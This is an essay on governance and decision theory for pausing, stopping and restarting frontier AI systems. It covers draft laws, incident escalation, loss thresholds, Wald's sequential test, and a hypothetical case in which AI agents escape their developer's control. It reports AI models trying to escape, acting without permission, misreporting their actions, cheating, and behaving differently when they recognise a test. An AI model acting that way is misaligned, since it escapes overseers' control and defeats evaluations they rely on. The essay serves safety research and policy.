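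A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's October account of it. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which alone could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Anthropic has confirmed circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

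Congress also has two broader bills before it. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department emergency powers and require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

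*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, proposes that each country prepare crisis powers that take effect when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions. National AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and advise, would have a formal role in the response. The proposal draws on the 2007–08 financial crash, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. The researchers conclude that responses to these crises worked better where institutions and expertise already existed.

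| Proposal | Who orders the stop | What justifies it | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June essay | The government | A failed safety test or unacceptable risk | Guarantees against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above the $1 billion or 50-person threshold | The judge decides before the stop |
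| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Chatham House | National governments | Triggers defined in advance | Time limits, courts and transparency |

The word "imminent" in the October draft could exclude distant harms that must be prevented soon. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and did not require the harm to be close. Suppose a company is hours away from publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon a year later. Those hours are the last chance to prevent the harm. A better test would be whether the time to act is about to run out.

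None of these powers is likely to be quick enough for the invented incident, in which the company has until 05:30 to order a shutdown. It therefore makes sense to leave the first stop with the company and give the government powers for slower decisions: blocking Tuesday's release, prolonging a pause that the company wants to end, or ordering a stop when the company has refused one. The company would still have to share its evidence early enough for officials to use those powers, and officials would need enough staff to judge it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for mandatory federal testing before release, which would constrain companies only to the extent that the testing agency could keep up with them.

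### Arbitrary power and regulatory capture

Critics of a blocking power fear that officials would use it against companies they dislike. The Trump administration had already named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that he had earlier criticised a 2025 bill requiring the Energy Department's approval before deployment as "a federally mandated veto point". Even a power that officials seldom use can make companies obedient. One person familiar with the Fable 5 affair told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

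Amodei's reply is to limit the power. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that his June proposal covers only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers, and that he also asks for guarantees against political favouritism. A stronger reply is that refusing to pass a law did not keep the government from stopping Fable 5, which it did without a published standard or a judge. A statute would reduce that discretion only if it closed off the government's other ways of stopping a model, as the October draft tries to do. But if the one remaining way is slow and has a high threshold, the government will miss some dangerous systems.

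The other worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the race between companies needs regulation but asks whether the industry should regulate it. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

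Anthropic's June framework partly answers the complaint about small competitors by exempting start-ups. It would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption does not stop large companies from using their influence to weaken the rules. The October draft, as reported, would let large companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. It would also override some state laws, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in November that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states are free to exceed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

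### When to tell other governments

Another government should be told about an incident when it can help prevent the harm or will have to deal with it. Waiting for proof of harm defeats much of the purpose. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require harm to have occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but never learn about the damage, because the damage happens on somebody else's systems.

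The researchers built an alternative with eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents. It marked five for international coordination and two for a lesser alert, and discarded three. Three kinds of event go straight to other governments, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, and loss of control by the developer. The model is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify such early warnings when three conditions hold together:

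- there is little time to intervene
- severe, irreversible harm is likely without action
- nobody can see both the source of the danger and its effects

The framework also groups smaller incidents with a common cause, so that several together can count as a warning. Ten cases are too few to show how often it would raise false alarms, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

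Existing reporting deadlines are too long for an incident that unfolds overnight. The state laws allow 24 and 72 hours, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. China's national guidelines for AI emergencies set out four levels of severity and a sequence of stages from prevention to recovery. They could help a Chinese official decide how to handle a warning, but only after the official receives it.

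In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Wilkinson and colleagues compare such channels to the line set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets officials pass on a warning and explain that an intrusion was an accident, which could matter a great deal if American agents broke into a Chinese network. A hotline alone does not oblige either side to report anything or stop a system. The channel's reporting thresholds and deadlines do not appear to be public.

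In the invented incident, the agents are outside their developer's control at 02:10, so the company should treat the alert as reportable before it has found any damage. Suppose the outside server is in another country, the authorities there need 90 minutes to disconnect it, and a warning takes an hour to pass through both governments. The home government must then send the warning by 03:40, nearly two hours before the company's own deadline for ordering a shutdown. To leave officials time to decide, the on-call engineer should call an agreed government contact as soon as the pause is ordered, without waiting for the head of safety. The call only needs to cover what the agents have reached, what the company has stopped, what it still doesn't know, and what help it needs.

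## Set the evidence needed to stop and to proceed

At 02:10 the on-call engineer in the invented incident has the authority to stop the agents, but she doesn't know whether they are doing harm. The alert may come from a mislabelled server or a test nobody registered. The company therefore has to decide in advance how likely the danger must be before she stops the agents, and how unlikely it must become before anyone restarts them.

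### The expected-loss threshold

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false stop, and *M* the cost of a missed stop, meaning the harm that stopping would have prevented. If the engineer stops the system, she loses *F* only if it was safe, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If she lets it run, her expected loss is p × M. Stopping is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

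**stop when p > F / (F + M)**

Suppose that keeping the agents off until Monday would cost $5 million in lost work, and that the theft of the model's weights would cost $2 billion. The threshold is 5 / 2,005, or about 0.25%. To check this, take 400 such alerts, of which one is real. Stopping every time means 399 false stops, which together cost just under $2 billion, about as much as the one theft. If one alert in 100 is real, the engineer should stop the agents, even though she will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

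Both costs are guesses, and the threshold depends on their ratio. If a false stop cost ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 2.4%. This uncertainty matters when an alert's probability falls between the two thresholds, but not when it is far above both.

*M* also has to include harm to outsiders, because a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, accepts that training may carry some expected damage if the developer can and does pay for it, but considers unbounded damage a very different case. An average is a poor guide in that case, because nobody gets the 399 other attempts over which the losses would even out.

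### Why restarting takes more evidence

The formula gives the same threshold for stopping a running system as for starting a stopped one. The system should be off at a probability of 0.3% and on at 0.2%. In practice, several factors make the standard for stopping differ from the standard for starting.

The cost of switching creates a gap between the thresholds for stopping and restarting. Suppose each stop or restart costs another $1 million in staff time and spoiled work. Stopping is then worthwhile only above (5 + 1) / 2,005, or 0.30%, and restarting only below (5 − 1) / 2,005, or 0.20%. Between those figures, the company should leave the agents as they are, running or stopped. This also keeps it from switching them on and off with every new rumour.

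A larger gap comes from what people can learn during a pause. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), studied choices such as whether to build on land that nobody could later restore. They showed that when better information is coming, a reversible option is worth more than a simple comparison of expected losses suggests, even to someone who does not mind risk.

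In the invented incident, suppose a four-hour pause costs $500,000 and gives the security team enough time to find out for certain whether the danger is real. The company can then replace the $5 million in the formula with $500,000, which lowers the threshold for a short pause to 0.025%. For the same reason, there is a case against restarting while a cheap and informative test is still running. Statisticians treat deciding when to end such an investigation as a sequential testing problem.

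The argument fails if nobody learns anything during the pause, since the company then faces the same risk four hours later. It is also weaker if the only way to learn about a system is to run it. In August 2026 OpenAI dealt with this by running smaller experiments while its largest training run was on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used these experiments to assess the model's behaviour and test its safeguards.

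The evidence for restarting also tends to come from people who want to restart. Suppose that after the alert, the probability that the system is dangerous is 1%, and the launch team then checks the system and reports finding nothing. If that team would report this 90% of the time when the system is safe and 60% of the time when it is dangerous, its report lowers the probability only to about 0.67%, which is still too high. If an outside team would report finding nothing 90% of the time when the system is safe but only 10% of the time when it is dangerous, its report would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.11%, which is low enough to restart.

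Some AI models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than a bad one is of danger. OpenAI's training guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that developers track this behaviour and block a training run if it exceeds limits they have set.

### How many votes it should take

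When several people review the evidence, the company has to decide how many of them must see a danger before it stops the system. Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each has a 0.7 probability of recognising a real danger and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm about a safe system. The chance that all five miss a real danger is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. The chance that at least one raises a false alarm about a safe system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The last column of the table uses the costs above and assumes the danger is real in 1% of cases.

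| Votes needed to stop | Dangers missed | Safe cases stopped | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 41% | $2.1 million |
| Two | 3.1% | 8.1% | $1.0 million |
| Three (a majority) | 16% | 0.9% | $3.3 million |
| Four | 47% | 0.05% | $9.4 million |
| Five | 83% | 0.001% | $16.6 million |

A majority vote, which most committees would choose out of habit, does worse than either of the rules above it. Requiring two votes is best here, but the best rule depends on the length of the pause. If the first pause lasts only four hours, so that a false stop costs $500,000, requiring a single vote becomes best, with an expected loss of about $250,000 against $660,000 for two votes. That supports letting one engineer order a short pause and asking for a second opinion before extending it.

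Sah and Stiglitz worked out the general form of this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared hierarchies, in which every evaluator must approve a project, with what they called polyarchies, in which any evaluator can approve it. Hierarchies turn down more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, so the better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do. A company that needs everyone's consent to keep a system running is a hierarchy in this sense.

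The figures in the table hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all five read the same summary and trust the same test, they may act as one reviewer, who misses 30% of dangers under any voting rule. If they share a single judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, and one vote is enough to stop, they miss 15% of dangers instead of 0.2%. Adding a sixth reviewer with the same briefing would barely help. Giving one of the five direct access to the logs, or a different test to run, would help more.

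OpenAI's guidelines, published in September 2026, use a single-vote rule. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist must review the safety case for a training run, and each can veto the run. With the error rates above, three independent reviewers would miss 2.7% of dangers and stop 27% of safe runs. But these three share an employer and read the same document, so their errors may not be independent. The guidelines partly correct for this by having another employee look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the veto power.

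### One stop and one release

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger of giving everyone the power to act alone. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, the member who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. The larger the group, the more likely somebody is to act by mistake, even if all of them mean well. The paper recommends that each member give weight to the group's judgement and hold back when the others would not act.

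This fits releases closely. Suppose five companies could each publish the weights of a similar dangerous model, and each independently has a 30% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 83%, as in the bottom row of the table, where one reviewer's approval is enough to keep a dangerous system running. No other company can undo the mistake. Requiring several independent approvals before release is therefore worth the delay to good releases, since the developer can come back with better evidence.

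The curse applies to stops as well, which is why a single-vote rule halts 41% of safe systems. A mistaken stop does much less damage, because colleagues can review and reverse it the same day. But the engineer should need other people's agreement for stops that are harder to reverse, such as deleting a model or publicly accusing another company.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen in the cold, and they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast for that night was below freezing.

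The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. They had seen serious damage on the coldest flight, but also some on a warm one. NASA's managers attacked the data as inconclusive, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch. Thiokol asked for a break to confer, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch over the objections of two engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven people on board.

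One of the two engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that his side had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, he said, contractors had to show that they were ready to fly. Because the burden was reversed, the launch went ahead despite weak data that would normally have delayed it.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate the risk. They put the probability of a catastrophic seal failure at at least 13% at 31°F, and at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. Using those minimum figures, launching made sense only if waiting would do more than about a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. They had the benefit of hindsight and included flights without damage, which the engineers had left out of their charts.

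In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the idea that managers simply overrode a clear warning. NASA and Thiokol had accepted damage to the seals for years, and NASA's managers routinely challenged contractors' data. Her account strengthens the case for a written standard, because the people in that meeting followed their usual habits and those habits did not protect the crew.

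### Why medical trials stop sooner for harm

Medical researchers often set different standards of proof for benefit and harm before a trial begins. The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone therapy on 16,608 women in the United States, and an independent board periodically checked the results against statistical limits adjusted for repeated checks. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports that these limits held the overall chance of stopping by mistake to 2.5% for benefit and 5% for harm. The board stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, instead of the planned 8.5, when breast cancer cases crossed the limit for harm and the treatment's risks appeared to outweigh its benefits.

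The difference comes from the consequences of each conclusion. Stopping a trial for harm protects the participants, and doctors don't need to be certain that a drug is dangerous to stop giving it to healthy people. Stopping for benefit may lead millions of others to take the drug, so a lucky early result can do a lot of damage. The same reasoning applies to an AI company deciding whether to pause or release a model.

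In trials, researchers count the same outcome in thousands of people and compare it with a control group, whereas an AI company may have one strange incident and no control. But a company can still copy two features of the trial. The trial's limits were written before anyone saw the results, and the people who applied them had nothing to gain from continuing.

### What AI companies required in 2026

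Preliminary signs that Astra had critical cyber capabilities were enough for OpenAI to stop in August. Its standards for resuming varied. Paused workloads had to meet the tougher security standard, and Help Net Security reports that staff assessed each one before letting it restart. An auditor could check these conditions. For its largest training run, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what people intend, but did not say how much would be enough.

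In September, OpenAI addressed the cause by cutting the models off from the internet before it resumed training. That did not show that the models had stopped trying to get out.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, without an incident prompting the decision. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview relayed by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Comparing a model with its predecessor gives a company a clear standard, but that standard is low if the predecessor was poor. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by shelving the model, because the older one was less than a month old and the company hoped to reuse the new one's base model.

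OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. It also says that a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run. This is a good rule for stopping because it lets developers act before harm occurs. The Indian Express notes that the paper's guidelines do not cover deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes them but doubts that following all of them would prove a sufficiently advanced system safe.

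In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and he expects it to track new capabilities. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

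This proposal covers stopping in more detail than proceeding. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make a simple comparison of the two companies' scores unfair. A commenter on the same post objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. If that is right, any limit that required such evidence before work resumed would last a long time.

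Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic delayed because it had decided that its next models needed better alignment and better security for their weights, not because of an incident. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues.

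The announcement gives a month for resuming and says what the company will work on, but it doesn't specify what published result would be enough to resume. So outsiders will be unable to tell in January whether Anthropic has met its higher standard or only reached the date. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company might have been due for a gap between training runs anyway. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

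### Standards for the invented company

The invented company could write down its own standards like this:

| Decision | Evidence needed | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for up to four hours | Agents have reached a system they are not authorised to use | Anyone who sees it |
| Extend until Monday | Nobody can explain the connection, or two of five reviewers think the danger is real | Security and safety staff |
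| Restart | Staff have found and fixed the cause, and a deliberate attempt to repeat the escape fails | A team with no stake in the launch |
| Release | The restart conditions, a safety case for public use, and a written answer to every dissent | The developers, checked by outside evaluators |

The table doesn't require proof that the risk is below 0.2%, because testing alone could rarely provide it. Even for a simple fault that occurs at random, the company would need about 1,500 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than one run in 500. Finding and removing the cause is usually faster, and it also works against an agent that waits for a better moment to misbehave.

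### If competitors keep going

A company that pauses may fear that a less careful rival will cause the same harm. The formula accounts for this because *M* includes only harm that the stop prevents. If a rival would cause 90% of the harm anyway, the preventable part falls from $2 billion to $200 million and the threshold rises to 2.4%. This matters for decisions about developing a new model, but it has little bearing on the incident at 02:10, because a competitor won't steal the company's weights if the company stops its agents from doing so.

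A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when somebody else does, the commenter argues, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The numbers are only illustrative, and every company can make the same argument about itself. If they all act on it, they all continue, including those that would prefer a general pause.

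*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) tries to solve this by proposing that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause similar work too. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. The arrangement could rest on public pressure, a contract, an auditor that all the companies hire, or law. Companies that agree to hold back products may face problems under competition law, although thezvi argues that this doesn't apply when they are responding to a law or a lawsuit. He also suggests a looser version in which Anthropic quietly holds back its next top models unless a rival catches up. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could host such arrangements.

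Companies can comply with the terms of an agreement and still evade its purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would pass any limit on how low perplexity can go. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would have to look for subtler ones. Companies could also keep improving their training methods during the pause and advance very quickly once it ended. The researchers still favour the limit because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later rush, but they want it to restrict improvements in training methods too.

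It also matters which work stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of its research continues. He thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from a waiting period of sixty to ninety days for every new model, during which a company may not use the model to improve its successors. He projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These are one group's uncertain projections, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it slows AI development.

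Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at six to twelve months, according to Mathur.

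### False alarms and the cost of delay

With a threshold of one in 400 (0.25%), nearly all stops will be false. The formula already includes the direct cost of false stops, but not the effect of staff learning to ignore alerts. If that effect added $20 million to the cost of each false stop, the threshold would rise to 1.2%. Making stops shorter and narrower is better than raising the threshold, because it reduces the cost of false stops without missing more dangers. For example, pausing one group of agents for an hour annoys fewer people than shutting down every model for several days.

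Delay can also deprive people of something they badly need. Amodei expects AI to speed up medical research, so holding back a safe and useful model hurts patients as well as shareholders. Those losses belong in *F* and grow with the length of the pause. If a six-week delay cost $500 million and the possible harm were still $2 billion, the danger would have to be at least 20% likely to justify the delay. The threshold would be lower for a model that could do far more harm. People who ask for a long pause should therefore say what they expect to learn or fix during it, and by when.

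## Decide how long to keep gathering evidence

Suppose the on-call engineer ordered the pause at 02:10 and the agents were off by 02:50. By breakfast the security team has some answers and asks for another hour to look further. Such requests sound sensible, and an investigator can nearly always find something else to check, so the company needs a rule for when to stop gathering evidence and decide.

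### When another hour is worth having

Another hour of investigation is worthwhile only if it could change the decision and the expected gain exceeds the loss from waiting. Decision theorists call this expected gain the value of information.

In the invented incident, the probability of danger is 1%, keeping the agents off until Monday costs $5 million, and the theft of the model's weights would cost $2 billion. With those costs, the company should restart the agents only if the probability of danger falls below 0.25%. Out of 1,000 such alerts, 10 would be real. Without further checks, the company would keep the agents off every time and lose $5 million in each of the 990 safe cases, a total of $4.95 billion.

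Suppose an outside team instead spends an hour on each case and clears 90% of the safe systems and 10% of the dangerous ones. The company then restarts 891 safe systems and one dangerous one. It loses $2 billion on the dangerous system and $495 million on the 99 safe systems it keeps off, for a total of just under $2.5 billion. The check saves about $2.5 million per alert, far more than the roughly $125,000 in work lost during an hour's pause.

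A check by the launch team would not help the company decide, because the company would keep the agents off regardless of the result. Even a clean report would leave the estimated danger above the threshold.

Repeated checks lose their value too. The table assumes that each check is as good as the outside team's and independent of the others:

| Check | Probability of danger beforehand | Value of the check |
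|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | $2.5 million |
| Second, if the first was clean | 0.11% | $1.5 million |
| Third, if the first two were clean | 0.01% | Nothing |

The second check is worth doing even though the probability is already low enough to restart, because a bad result would reverse the decision. A bad result on the third check would only raise the probability back to 0.11%, and the company would still restart. Before granting another hour, the head of safety should therefore ask which finding would change the decision, and should decide without the extra hour if nobody can name one.

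Waiting costs more while the agents are still running. If a dangerous system had a 5% chance of doing irreversible harm during the hour, the wait would add about $1 million in expected losses, and the first check would still be worth it. At 20%, the wait would add about $4 million, and the company should stop the agents without waiting for the result.

### Wald's sequential test

When evidence arrives in small pieces, someone has to judge after each piece whether there is enough. The US Navy faced this problem in the Second World War, when it compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how Navy captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds. The economists Milton Friedman and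 Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

His solution was the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out in full. The invented company could use it to decide whether to restart the agents:

1. **Choose the tolerated error rates.** The company accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm (α) and a 0.1% chance of missing a real danger (β).
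2. **Turn them into two limits.** The upper limit is (1 − β) / α, or about 10. The lower limit is β / (1 − α), or 1/900.
3. **Make an observation.** Staff run the agents in a sealed copy of their working environment and record whether they try to get out.
4. **Update the likelihood ratio.** This number starts at 1. After each run, staff multiply it by the probability of that result if the agents are dangerous, divided by its probability if they are safe.
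5. **Compare the ratio with the limits.** At 10 or more, the company treats the agents as dangerous. At 1/900 or less, it treats them as safe. Anywhere in between, staff do another run.

The company concludes that the agents are dangerous once the evidence is about 10 times more likely if they are dangerous than if they are safe. To conclude that they are safe, it needs evidence that is about 900 times more likely if they are safe than if they are dangerous.

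Suppose dangerous agents try to escape in 30% of runs, and safe agents do something that looks like an attempt in 5%. An attempt then multiplies the ratio by 6 (30 / 5), and a clean run multiplies it by 0.74 (70 / 95). A short test might go like this:

| Run | Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.74 |
| 2 | Attempt | 4.4 |
| 3 | Clean | 3.3 |
| 4 | Attempt | 19.5: treat as dangerous |

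Confirming safety would take 23 clean runs in a row. On average, the test would last about 30 runs if the agents were safe and fewer than 10 if they were dangerous. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average.

The ratio measures how much the evidence should change the probability of danger, not the probability itself. A ratio of 10 raises a probability of 1% to only 9%, so agents that fail the test are still probably safe, though 9% is far more than enough to justify keeping them off. A ratio of 1/900 would lower even a 69% probability to 0.25%. Such a strict limit suits a company that has little idea of the initial probability of danger. A company that could trust its initial figure of 1% would need a ratio of only about 1/4 to reach 0.25%.

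### Where AI evaluations break the assumptions

Wald's guarantee depends on three assumptions: staff know how likely each result is under both hypotheses, the observations are independent, and their source is unbiased. Evaluations of AI models can violate all three.

Nobody knows whether dangerous agents would try to escape in 30% of runs. Engineers testing projectiles could fire more of them to measure a rate like this, but a company may never have seen this fault before. It is also doubtful that the runs are independent, because one model may behave the same way in all 23 runs of one task, which would make them little more than one observation. Varying the task, the tools and the obstacles would help.

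Bias is the hardest problem, because some models recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose dangerous agents recognise the test in 80% of runs and then act like safe ones. They would try to escape in only 10% of runs. Their chance of producing 23 clean runs in a row would be 9%, about 90 times the tolerated error rate. Staff who knew about the problem could require 126 clean runs instead. If the agents recognised the test every time, no number of runs would be enough.

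The direction of the bias also varies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their performance depended on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose, correctly or incorrectly, did. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

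A small experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, a company can't assume that its tests always exaggerate the danger or always hide it.

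Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested would not remove the bias. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found that a simple classifier could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity. But at least 94% of the models' answers to test questions showed no sign of this awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that test awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits, so a model that looks unaware on one measure may look aware on another.

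Developers often report how common test awareness is without estimating its effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but published little on whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. To use such an audit in Wald's test, staff need an estimate of that effect.

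More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes simulations in which models suspect a test about as rarely as they do in real use. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) cautions that test results may overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use, and newer models are better at spotting artificial details, such as a simulated tool that gives inconsistent answers. For the invented company, the best evidence may be the logs from before 02:10, when the agents were doing real work. Staff should give clean results from the sealed runs less weight than the formula does.

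### How a deadline changes the rule

Wald's test can go on indefinitely. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out what changes when time may run out. In their model, an observer watches a stream of evidence and must decide which of two hypotheses is true. The penalty for a wrong answer is one unit, and each moment of delay adds a small penalty. Missing the deadline carries a penalty of at least half a unit, which is the expected penalty for a blind guess.

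The best policy is still to answer when the probability crosses an upper or lower limit, but the two limits converge as time passes and eventually meet. At the last opportunity, the observer should answer however weak the evidence is. One step earlier, the observer should wait only if one more observation could change which answer is better supported, and by enough to justify the delay. If the observer is unsure when the deadline will fall, the limits should converge sooner.

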